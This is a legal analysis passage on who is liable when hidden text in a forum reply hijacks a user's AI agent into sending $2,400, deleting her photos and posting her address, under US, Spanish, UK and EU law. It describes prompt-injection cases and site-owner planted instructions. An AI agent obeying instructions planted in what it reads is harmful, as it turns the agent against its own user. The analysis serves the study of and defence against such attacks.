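Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states to make attacks on information systems a crime. Illegal access (Article 3) is an offence only if the offender infringes a security measure, and Mara's attacker could argue that they infringed none, since her agent was already logged in. Article 5 has no such condition and covers anyone who intentionally deletes, damages or alters computer data without right, except in minor cases, so it fits what the attacker did to her photos. Directive 2019/713, on payment fraud, covers people who cause an unlawful transfer of money by entering or transmitting computer data without right.

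Spain's Criminal Code contains both offences. Under Article 249, it is fraud to obtain an unauthorised transfer through "computer manipulation or a similar artifice", wording broad enough to cover a prompt injection. Article 264, on damage to data, requires a serious act with a serious result, so a court might acquit the poster if Mara had a backup. Spanish criminal courts can usually award compensation in the same proceedings, including for distress. This would spare Mara a separate lawsuit, which makes a Spanish prosecution more useful to her than an American one.

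The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 avoids several of the American difficulties. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to data. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so it doesn't matter that the attacker had never heard of Mara. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair data or a computer's operation, or who is reckless about doing so. The prankster might therefore be guilty too. The argument that only software was deceived also fails, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine with no human involved.

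### Instructions that site owners plant

Many of the injections that site operators plant are harmless, such as a notice telling AI companies not to reuse an article or a hidden phrase that exposes applicants who use chatbots.

Owners who go further may say that they are defending their property against trespassing bots. It is disputed whether an unwanted agent is trespassing. A California federal court held in *Craigslist v. 3Taps* that a company broke the CFAA by getting around a block on its IP addresses, while Kerr argues that such blocks are only speed bumps on an open web. Even if the agent is trespassing, that alone does not justify an attack. The CFAA exempts authorised law enforcement but not private self-defence. American courts have taken a similar view of physical traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's highest court upheld damages for a trespasser shot by a spring gun in an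 empty farmhouse.

A sensible dividing line is where the instruction takes effect. Site owners have a good case for controlling what an agent does on their own site. An owner whose text makes the agent delete the user's files or send money is in the same position as Mara's attacker. Text that only makes an agent produce nonsense falls in between, because it wastes the user's money but a prosecutor would struggle to show damage as the CFAA defines it.

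### Finding the attacker and collecting the money

At first Mara knows only the poster's username. In the United States she can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the forum, which may have the poster's email and IP addresses. A second subpoena, to the internet provider, may produce a name. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required claimants to produce evidence for each element of their claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. Mara can produce that evidence only if she, her vendor or the forum kept a copy of the reply.

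An attacker who used a throwaway email address and a virtual private network, which hides the user's internet address, will probably stay anonymous. The payment is often a better lead, although the receiving account may belong to a go-between. The police can demand records that Mara can't, but they may not spend much time on a single theft of $2,400. They would have more reason to act if the same reply had hijacked hundreds of agents.

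Even a named attacker may live abroad or have no money. The attacker's liability insurance won't help, because California bars insurers from covering wilful acts. A lawyer would soon cost more than the $2,400. Small claims court is cheap, but Mara would first need to name the attacker and serve them with papers.

### The verdict on Mara's attacker

| Loss | US federal charge | Civil claim in California | Route in Spain |
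|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | CFAA (a)(4), wire fraud | Conversion, § 496(c), § 502 | Computer fraud, with compensation |
| Photos | CFAA (a)(5)(A) | § 502, conversion if a court treats files as property | Damage to data, if serious |
| Home address | CFAA (a)(2) | § 502, and possibly a privacy claim | Privacy and data protection law |

If Mara can identify the attacker, she should win in both California and Spain. Compensation will be easiest to get for the lost money and hardest to get for the exposure of her address. Her sister lost no money or data, so she has only the privacy claims. But an attacker who took ordinary precautions will probably never appear in court, and Mara will then have to seek compensation from the companies she can already identify, beginning with the forum.

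## The hosting platform under Section 230

Mara's complaint against the forum is that the hostile reply was still there for her agent to read six days after a researcher reported it. Ignoring a specific warning would be very damaging evidence in an ordinary negligence case, but it usually makes no difference when someone sues an American website over a user's post.

### The statute and the three-part test

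Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after courts had held that online services that removed some offensive posts were liable for the ones they missed. Those rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all. The operative sentence, § 230(c)(1) in *47 USCS § 230*, forbids treating the provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Another subsection overrides inconsistent state law, including the negligence law that Mara would rely on. The exceptions cover federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims, and none fits her case.

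In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, turned that sentence into a three-part test. The statute protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service,
2. the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and
3. someone else provided the information.

The forum is plainly an interactive computer service, and the attacker wrote the reply. Most disputes are about the second condition. Courts look past the name of the claim and ask what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability. The statute bars the claim if the defendant would have had to monitor other people's content, according to the Ninth Circuit's *California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). Mara would naturally argue that the forum should have screened replies for injections, or at least taken this one down. Both are decisions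 about what to publish, so the statute bars her claim.

The same is true of all three of her losses. Her agent posted the address from her own account, so the forum did not create that post either. Mara may be able to delete the post, but her sister can't, and her sister has no better claim against the forum for leaving it up.

### Why the researcher's report does not help

The leading case on warnings is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user advertised T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received abusive calls and complained to AOL several times, but more advertisements appeared. He argued that Section 230 protected only publishers and that AOL was a distributor. Under the common law of defamation, a distributor such as a bookseller can be liable once it knows what it is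 selling.

The Fourth Circuit rejected this, treating distributors as a kind of publisher. It also reasoned that if every complaint created a risk of liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Holmes calls the decision influential in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview. A California appeals court refused to follow it, but the state's supreme court reversed that ruling in 2006 in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, according to Internet Library. Mara would sue in a California court, which has to follow *Barrett*, because federal courts generally require more than $75,000 at stake in a state-law dispute and her claim is too small.

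The Fourth Circuit's worry about over-removal is less convincing for injections than for defamation. A moderator can rarely tell whether an insulting post is true, but a hidden instruction to send money is easy to recognise once somebody points it out, and deleting it silences no honest speaker. Even so, the rule applies however obvious the problem was. European law gives a report like the researcher's far more weight.

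### Green v. America Online and text aimed at machines

Mara's lawyer might argue instead that the reply was not "information", because the attacker wrote it to control a machine and did not intend any person to see it. The closest precedent, the Third Circuit's decision in *Green v. America Online* (Rosenn, 2003), is against her. That case involved a program whose only purpose was to disrupt someone else's computer.

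John Green was in an AOL chat room when another user sent a "punter", a program that froze his computer. Green put his loss at five hours of work, or about $400. He reported the user and sent more evidence when AOL asked for it, but according to the complaint, AOL did nothing effective. Green sued for negligence, arguing that "information" in Section 230 means the communication of knowledge and does not include "an unseen signal that halts someone's computer". The court rejected this reading, noting that a dictionary definition of "information" includes "signal" and that Green's narrow reading would defeat the statute's purpose. It held that monitoring, screening and deleting content are a publisher's work, so Section 230 protected AOL.

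A forum reply in ordinary English surely counts as information if an unreadable signal does. The forum's position is also slightly better than AOL's was, because the punter froze Green's computer directly, whereas the reply did nothing until another company's agent read and acted on it.

*Green* has weaknesses as a precedent. The plaintiff had no lawyer, the court dealt with the meaning of "information" in one paragraph, and the decision does not bind courts in California. Mara could argue that Congress wanted to protect speech between people, and that hidden text addressed to software is closer to a tool for breaking in. But if malicious code were not information, email providers and file hosts would also lose their protection whenever a customer uploaded a virus, and would have to scan everything to avoid liability. Courts have read Section 230 to prevent that sort of duty, so I expect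 them to follow *Green*.

### Failure to warn

Since Mara can't sue over the forum's failure to remove the reply, she needs a claim based on something else the forum did or failed to do. The defendant in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) ran a networking site for models. Two men used it to find women, whom they lured to fake auditions and raped. The company allegedly knew about the men from an outside source. The Ninth Circuit let a victim sue for failure to warn, because a warning would not have required the company to change or remove anything its users had posted.

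The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), a non-precedential decision of November 3, limits this kind of failure-to-warn claim to a known conspiracy that operates independently of the site's publishing. Mara's forum also learned of a specific danger from an outsider and kept quiet, but the attack on her was a post, so the forum would have been warning her about its own content. Arguing that the forum should have given a general notice that hostile text may be present wouldn't help her either, because the same decision found no duty to warn users of a general possibility of harm.

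### A reporting system that does not work

The court in *Doe v. Facebook* let another of the claimant's claims proceed. She alleged that Instagram had no adequate way to report sex trafficking and no tool that led to a prompt response. The court reasoned that Meta could improve its reporting system without necessarily having to monitor posts. It relied on *Doe 1 v. Twitter*, a 2025 decision that the Supreme Court left in place on May 18, 2026, when it denied the plaintiffs' petition in *Doe v. X Corp.*

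Whether this helps Mara depends on what happened to the report during the six days. If it went to an inbox that nobody read, she can blame the reporting system. If a moderator read it and decided to leave the reply up, or hadn't yet decided, the forum will call that a publishing decision. She would also have to prove that a better system would have got the reply removed in time. Even if Section 230 doesn't bar her claim, it may still fail, because the Ninth Circuit left the trial court to decide whether California law recognises such a claim.

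### Defective design

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo, and the parents said it encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because Snap's duty to design a safe product did not depend on what anyone posted.

Mara could base a design argument on the forum's formatting tools if they let users post text that agents can read but people can't see. The forum could fix this by making all text visible or by deleting invisible characters from every post, without staff having to read any replies. This is her best design argument because it avoids the usual objection that the claimant is really demanding moderation.

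A claim that the platform was defectively designed because it allowed invisible text probably still fails. Snapchat's speed filter was allegedly dangerous whatever the photo showed, while invisible text harms nobody unless a user writes something harmful in it. Altering posts before they appear is also a traditional publishing function. Courts have been strict about such claims. In *Doe v. Facebook*, for example, the court barred a claim that Meta should have checked users' identities and ages, even though the checks would have happened before anyone posted anything.

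Some design claims get much further. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, and Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230 (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to its platforms. Mara would find that argument harder to answer than this plaintiff would, since her losses came from one particular reply.

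### The platform's own recommendations

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "blackout challenge". The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect it. In a footnote, the court acknowledged that this holding might be in tension with *Green*. *Green* may still apply to Mara's facts, because AOL had not recommended the punter to anyone.

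California's federal courts take the opposite view of recommendations. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, the plaintiffs claimed that Facebook's algorithms had spread posts inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Ninth Circuit held in April 2026 that matching users with content is publishing, but all three judges criticised the precedents behind that result. Nelson wrote separately that the court had read the statute too broadly, as did Berzon in an opinion that Fletcher joined. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, criticised them for raising the issue. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In November, the court in *Doe v. Facebook* still applied the older precedents.

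None of this would change much for Mara, because she chose the thread herself and her agent would have read the reply wherever it stood on the page. Even Berzon's narrower definition of a publisher, quoted in the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, includes deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, so a forum that only leaves a reply up would keep its protection. The result could differ if a site's algorithm had put the hostile post in a feed that Mara's agent was reading for her.

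### Promises the forum made

A company that promises to do something about harmful posts can be liable for breaking the promise. *Barnes* applied this principle to Yahoo after an employee assured a woman that the company would take down fake profiles of her made by her former boyfriend. *Calise v. Meta* (2024) extended it to written terms. Two Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent ads based their contract claims on Meta's stated commitments to act against fraudulent advertisers. The Ninth Circuit let those claims continue but barred their negligence claim.

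A contract claim is Mara's most promising route. If the forum's terms say that it will remove malicious content when someone reports it, the researcher's report becomes useful, because it shows that the forum had to act and didn't. The claim also avoids the negligence rule against recovering pure economic loss, so it could cover the $2,400.

The promise would have to be quite specific, though. Rosen's *Section 230 Under Fire* reports that the Ninth Circuit found Grindr's assurance of a safe environment too general to enforce. Green's contract claim failed because AOL's agreement disclaimed liability for failing to remove messages. Section 230 can bar even a contract claim if it attacks a publishing decision, as happened when a Canadian news site sued Meta for closing its account (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). If the forum had promised only the researcher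 that it would delete the reply, that wouldn't help Mara either, since she didn't know about the promise or rely on it.

### Helping to create the content

A platform loses protection for content it helped develop. Courts require the platform to have contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, so supplying a text box or a formatting menu is not enough. In *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), scammers used videos of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to promote a fake Bitcoin giveaway. A California appeals court left room for a claim based on the verification badges YouTube had given the scammers' channels, because the badges were YouTube's own statements.

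By contrast, a federal judge dismissed a suit over scam investment advertisements on Meta's platforms in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created them, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*. Mara's forum did even less than Meta, which sold the advertising space. The forum would be more exposed to liability if it had marked the attacker as a trusted member and Mara's agent had relied on that label. If the forum's own AI had repeated the injection in a summary, that would raise the further question of who created the summary, which also arises for agent vendors.

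### The cost of defending a claim that fails

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A platform can still ask the trial judge to dismiss the case at the start, but if the judge refuses, the platform normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. This makes Section 230 less valuable to platforms, although it doesn't change which claims the statute defeats.

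Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will remove lawful posts to avoid this expense. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, regard early dismissal as the law's main benefit. They also cite the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says the court got the legislative history wrong. Congress added the words "no cause of action may be brought" during the final negotiations. Kosseff reads them as an attempt to stop litigation, while the court thought they might be redundant.

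The ruling concerns appeals in federal courts, so it wouldn't directly govern Mara's case. Even with a very good defence, a small forum might pay her $2,400 to avoid a larger legal bill.

### Whether the forum would owe a duty without the statute

Even without Section 230, Mara would have to show that the forum owed her a duty of care. The law does not recognise duties to software, so the forum would have to owe the duty to her as the person whose agent visited the site. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant generally has no duty to protect someone from a third party unless it helped create the danger or has a special relationship with either of them. A shop has such a relationship with customers on its premises, but courts have been reluctant to find one between a website and its users.

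*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) shows how such a claim can fail. After a man died from fentanyl-laced heroin bought from someone he had met through a website, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his mother's claims. It also found that the site owed him no duty, because its features were neutral and had not created the risk. One fact, the warning about a particular post, would distinguish Mara's case. A judge might find it unreasonable to leave up a post known to be dangerous when removing it takes a few seconds.

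Mara also probably couldn't recover the $2,400, because it is a pure economic loss and California's supreme court reaffirmed the rule against recovering such losses in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). She would have a better chance of recovering for the photos if the court treated their deletion as property damage. She could also allege that the forum aided the attacker, but in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because they had failed to remove content from the group behind it.

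The forum might also raise the First Amendment. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check its accuracy. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other decisions had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might resemble the charts. Text written to operate an agent is arguably similar to the charts too. That would weaken the attacker's free speech defence, but the forum could still argue that it didn't write the text or know what it was before receiving the report.

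### Terms that ban agents

Many sites forbid automated visitors in their terms of service. Such a ban does not affect the forum's protection under Section 230, which applies whether the reader is a person or a program, but it could matter if the statute were repealed.

The ban binds Mara only if she agreed to it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that users could reach only through a link they had no particular reason to open. But Mara has an account, so she probably ticked a box accepting the forum's terms. The forum would then argue that she brought the danger on herself by sending an agent where she had promised not to. A California jury could reduce her damages for that without rejecting her claim.

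The ban could also hurt the forum, since it shows that the forum expected agents to come. If the forum took no steps to keep them out, Mara could call the ban an attempt to shift the blame. She might cite *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), where California's supreme court held that a landowner may owe reasonable care even to uninvited visitors, though the comparison is limited because that case was about physical premises. A separate clause excluding liability would help the forum more than the ban. California courts often enforce such clauses for ordinary negligence but generally not for gross negligence, and Mara would argue that ignoring a precise warning for six days was gross negligence.

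### Congress and the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has never decided how far Section 230 reaches. It took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds. It has recently declined to review the Twitter case, as well as Ninth Circuit decisions involving Grindr, Meta and the messaging app Yolo. In 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the statute might not protect distributors who know that content is unlawful. Adopting that view would help Mara more than any other change. It would reopen the argument Zeran lost, and the researcher's report would then matter, though Mara would still have to establish a duty.

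Senators from both parties introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 after a two-year delay, but courts were still applying the statute in November 2026. Other proposals would amend it, including a draft from Senator Warner's office that replaces the word "information" with "speech" and requires platforms to prove that the defence applies. That wording would undermine *Green*, because a signal that freezes a computer is hard to call speech. Mara's case would be less clear, since the reply is written in sentences. The draft also removes protection where a platform was paid to make the speech available, which could expose marketplaces that sell prominent placement for listings.

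The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have removed immunity for claims involving generative AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*. The bill targeted companies that provide or use generative AI, so it would have had little effect on a forum that merely hosted the attacker's text.

Congress has more recently focused on children. A Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, which conflict with a package the House has already passed (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in November senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill. Protections for children would not help an adult whose agent followed instructions in a forum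 reply.

### The verdict on Mara's forum in California

Mara would probably recover nothing from the forum for any of the three losses. Section 230 bars a claim that the forum should have found or removed the reply, and the researcher's warning doesn't change that. Her best chance is a contract claim, if the forum's terms clearly promise to remove reported attacks. That claim could get her the $2,400 unless the terms cap or exclude damages. A claim over a broken reporting system might survive an early motion to dismiss, but she would still face the problems of duty and economic loss. Her sister probably can't bring even the contract claim, because she may never have accepted the forum's terms.

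## The hosting platform under European law

In Spain, Mara's forum could lose its protection from liability because it ignored the report for six days. European law protects a host from liability for illegal content only if the host doesn't know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. Losing this protection only removes a defence, so Mara still needs a claim under Spanish or EU law.

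### The hosting exemption

Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) governs the liability of hosting platforms. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official law database, lists the Act as in force. The Act covers foreign companies that have a substantial connection to the Union, such as a significant number of users in a member state. It therefore covers an American forum with many members in Spain, but not a forum whose only connection to the Union is that people in Spain can open it.

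A service that stores information for its users is not liable for that information if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.
2. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it.

The reference to damages matters to Mara because awareness is easier to prove than actual knowledge. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU Court of Justice interpreted the same words in an older directive and asked whether a diligent business should have identified the illegality from the facts it had. A forum can therefore lose the exemption even if nobody there concluded that the post was illegal.

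A forum keeps the exemption even if its operator has read about prompt injection and assumes that some threads contain it. Merely indexing or recommending posts automatically doesn't remove the exemption either. Article 8 also forbids any general duty to monitor what users post, so Mara can't argue that the forum should have searched every reply for hidden text. This part of her case fails in Spain, as it does in California.

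A forum does not lose the exemption just because it chooses to search for injections, provided it acts diligently and in good faith (Article 7). But if it finds a hostile post, it then knows about that post and has to act.

### Whether the hostile reply is illegal content

Article 3(h) defines illegal content as information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, breaches EU law or the law of a member state. The definition covers information in any form and doesn't require that a person be able to see or understand it, so the argument in *Green v. America Online* about whether a signal to a machine counts as information would matter little in Europe.

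The DSA does not make any text illegal, though, so Mara has to show that the reply broke another law. She also has to show that it did so before her agent read it, because the researcher reported it earlier, when it may not have harmed anyone. Even if it had harmed no one, posting the instruction to send money was at least arguably an attempt at computer fraud under Article 249 of Spain's Criminal Code, which also punishes people who make or possess any means specifically designed for such fraud. The instruction to delete files is less straightforward, because the EU rules on hacking tools refer to computer programs and passwords, and a sentence in Spanish or English may be neither, but the reply is illegal content if either instruction is illegal.

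Many other injections, such as notices against reusing an article, would not qualify. Hidden text that promotes a seller's washing machine may breach consumer law, but the EU's test for unfair commercial practices is based on how a practice affects the average consumer. Courts would have to decide how to apply that test when software makes the choice.

Whether content is illegal also depends on its context. In its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start), the DSA gives the example of an eyewitness video of a crime, which is not illegal content merely because it shows an illegal act. A tutorial that quotes an injection to explain it should be legal for the same reason. An agent might still obey the quotation, but the DSA would not require the forum to remove it.

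### What the researcher's notice had to contain

Article 16 requires every host, however small, to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Anyone can send a notice, so it doesn't matter that the researcher was not a victim. The reporting system must make it possible to include four things:

| Required element | What the researcher should have supplied |
|---|---|
| Reasons why the content is illegal | A copy of the hidden text, and an explanation that it orders AI agents to send a reader's money to a stranger |
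| Exact location | A link to the reply itself, with instructions for revealing the text |
| Name and email address | The researcher's own |
| Statement of good faith | Confirmation that the researcher believes the notice is accurate and complete |

Under Article 16, a notice gives the forum knowledge if a diligent host could identify the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". Taking a stranger's money is clearly a crime, but the text that attempts it is hidden. A moderator who opens the link sees a harmless reply, and a notice saying only "prompt injection in this thread" might not tell them what to look for. Article 16 excuses hosts only from detailed legal analysis, so if the notice explains how to reveal the text, a diligent forum would take the minute needed to check.

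The researcher would have a harder job if the injection read like helpful advice, as the comments that Shapira and colleagues tested did. A recording of an agent being hijacked would help, but the forum could reasonably ask whether the poster intended that result.

A notice that lacks one of the four elements may still count. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court of Justice treated even an imprecise notice as a factor in deciding what the host should have realised. The researcher's choice of reporting button could be a bigger problem. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, points out that when platforms review a report as a breach of their own terms, they don't have to confirm receipt or tell the reporter what they decided. If the researcher clicked "spam", the forum may argue that it never received an Article 16 notice. Mara would answer that liability under Article 6 depends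 on what the forum knew, whichever button the researcher used.

EU DisinfoLab also criticises regulators for focusing on particular kinds of illegal content, including financial scams, while letting platforms keep cumbersome reporting systems. A security organisation that expects to report many injections could apply to become a "trusted flagger", whose notices platforms must handle first. Individuals can't apply, so the researcher didn't have this option.

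### What six days of inaction means

The forum had to confirm receipt, decide in a timely and diligent manner, and tell the researcher the result. The DSA sets no fixed deadline. How fast a host must act depends on the type of content and the urgency, and under the recitals it should act without delay when someone's life or safety is at risk.

If the notice was clear, six days of silence from Mara's forum was very probably too long. For comparison, EU law gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. A German law that the DSA has since replaced gave social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and generally seven days for other illegal posts. The forum might cite the seven days, but that period was for posts whose legality took time to assess. The forum could have hidden the reply within minutes and examined it afterwards, and each day of delay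 exposed more agents to it.

The forum would have a better defence if it had asked the researcher for proof on the first day and was waiting for an answer. If nobody had read the inbox, its defence would be poor, because an adequate notice counts as giving knowledge under Article 16. If Mara's agent had visited the thread only an hour after the researcher's report, the forum would almost certainly have kept its exemption.

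### What Mara must prove once the exemption is gone

According to recital 17, the DSA establishes only when a host cannot be liable for users' content, and other law determines whether it is liable. For Mara, that is mainly Article 1902 of Spain's Civil Code, which requires anyone who negligently causes damage, by an act or an omission, to repair it.

Spanish law suits her better than American negligence law in two respects. It has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss, so she can claim the $2,400, and damages for distress could cover the lost photos. Since she is complaining about an omission, she has to show that the forum had a duty to act, and its duties under Article 16 are good evidence of one. Spanish courts have held forum operators liable before. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the singer Ramoncín against the operator of alasbarricadas.org over insults that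 users had posted. However, that claim rested on a law protecting personal honour, and the insults were obvious to any reader.

Causation is harder to establish. The forum will argue that the attacker's crime and the vendor's weak agent caused the loss. Spanish courts can treat a third party's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but this defence is less persuasive when someone had warned the forum about that crime. If the court finds several parties responsible and can't separate their shares, it may hold each liable for the full amount. Mara could then collect the full amount from the forum, leaving the forum to pursue the vendor. She generally has one year to bring the claim.

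Article 54 of the DSA offers a second route by giving "recipients of the service" a right to seek compensation for losses caused by a host's breach of its obligations. Mara is a recipient because she uses the forum to find information, and the definition doesn't require her to read it herself. But Article 6 sets a condition for keeping an exemption, so failing to meet it is not in itself a breach of an obligation. She would have to rely on the forum's failure to decide on the notice in time, and prove that a timely decision would have led to removal.

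If the forum objects that the duty to process notices exists only for the benefit of people who send them, Mara could cite Recital 52, which lists the property rights of people affected by illegal content among the interests the rules protect. She could also use Article 14, which requires hosts to enforce their own terms diligently. If the forum's terms ban malicious content, she may not need the very specific promise that a Californian contract claim requires.

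She could also complain to Spain's coordinator for the DSA. Coordinators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but none of that money would go to her. In May 2025 the European Commission decided to take Spain to court for failing to give its coordinator the necessary powers.

### Marketplaces that look like the seller

If the hostile text had been in a seller's listing on a marketplace, Article 6(3) might apply. It removes the exemption where the marketplace presents information or a sale in a way that would make an average consumer think the marketplace, or someone under its control, provided the information or made the sale. This could happen if the site sold the washing machine under its own name or didn't reveal the seller's identity until after the purchase.

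The test depends on what a consumer would believe, so it shouldn't matter that Mara's agent found the seller's name somewhere in the page's code. But Article 6(3) affects only liability under consumer protection law. It would help Mara if her agent had bought a machine that never arrived, but it would help her much less if the listing had made the agent send $2,400 to a stranger. It would rarely apply to hostile reviews of the kind Wang and colleagues tested, since shoppers know that other customers write reviews.

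Unless it is a small business, a marketplace must also collect sellers' names, addresses and payment details before letting them trade, and try to check these details. A victim should therefore find it easier to trace an attacker who is a seller than one who posts on a forum. Payment rules that EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 would also make platforms repay payment providers for some frauds that the platforms had failed to remove.

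### The largest platforms

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments must cover the spread of illegal content, effects on privacy and consumer protection, and deliberate manipulation of the service, including "automated exploitation". Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable measures against the risks they find, such as changing the design of the site or handling notices faster.

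Injected text fits this description well, and deleting invisible characters from posts would be one such measure. But the DSA does not mention prompt injection, and apparently no Commission guidance, published risk assessment or major platform policy names it as a risk to visitors' agents. Villanueva (2026) notes in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that "systemic risk" is broad and poorly defined, and that it is unclear whether a single incident can qualify. An attack that hijacked thousands of agents would be a stronger case than Mara's.

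Only the Commission enforces these two articles. Mara could try to base an Article 54 claim on them if her forum were large enough, but she would have to show which precaution the platform should have taken and that this precaution would have stopped the reply, which is much harder than proving that the platform ignored the notice.

### Russmedia and the posted address

Mara's address is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in addition to the DSA. The GDPR places most duties on "controllers", the people or companies that decide why and how to use personal data. The EU Court of Justice widened platforms' responsibility under these rules in *Russmedia* (December 2, 2025).

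In 2018, an anonymous user of a Romanian advertising site posted a false advertisement in which a woman appeared to offer sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025), a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the award, ruling that Russmedia was only a host. A third court then asked the CJEU for guidance.

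The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that the Court looked at Russmedia's terms, which let it copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes. The Court also noted that Russmedia set the conditions for displaying advertisements and allowed anonymous ones. As a controller, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, Russmedia had to refuse publication unless the person described had given explicit consent or another exception applied. Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption as a defence to a breach of these duties.

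Lawyers disagree about how far the Russmedia judgment reaches. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, considers it significant for platforms that publish user-generated content containing personal data. Woods thinks the reasoning could cover ordinary posts, since many sites have similar terms and allow anonymous users, and Linklaters agrees in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* According to an analysis on LexBlog, however, the ruling depends on very specific facts and the Court dealt with the hosting exemption too briefly.

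The judgment interpreted the older E-Commerce Directive, which excluded data protection from its scope, whereas the DSA is only "without prejudice" to data protection law. Woods considers it unclear whether the change of wording matters. Linklaters expects the same result under the DSA, and recital 10 of the DSA supports that view because it leaves the protection of personal data solely to the EU's data protection rules.

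*Russmedia* would still help Mara less than it first appears. The ruling, which the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-492/23*, requires marketplaces to screen content before publication only for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) leaves out that limit and summarises the duty as covering personal data. A home address is not normally sensitive data. Even if the agent had posted Mara's medical records, the forum's check could have failed to stop it, because the post came from her own account and confirming the account holder's identity does not show whether she or a hijacked agent wrote the post.

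If the forum is a controller, it must still follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, which include erasing personal data on request in many cases. The researcher's notice doesn't help here because it concerned the hostile reply and was sent before the address was online. But if Mara or her sister asks the forum to delete the address and it delays without good reason, either can claim compensation under Article 82. The sister doesn't need to have used the forum. Claimants must prove harm, which can include distress. According to Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments*, courts do not consider how serious the controller's fault was when they set compensation for non-financial harm.

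Woods points out that a site can hardly find sensitive data without scanning everything, although Article 8 of the DSA forbids general monitoring duties. The Court said that the GDPR checks are not general monitoring but didn't explain why. Woods also asks whether such checks could make a platform lose its neutral status and therefore its liability exemption for other claims. Article 7 partly resolves this, because a host doesn't lose the exemption solely for taking steps that EU law requires.

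Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Does social media's liability shield still hold after recent EU court rulings?* that *Russmedia* and two later cases point to greater responsibility for platforms that influence how content spreads or learn about it through business dealings with its creators. This applies more to social media feeds than to a forum thread that Mara chose herself.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

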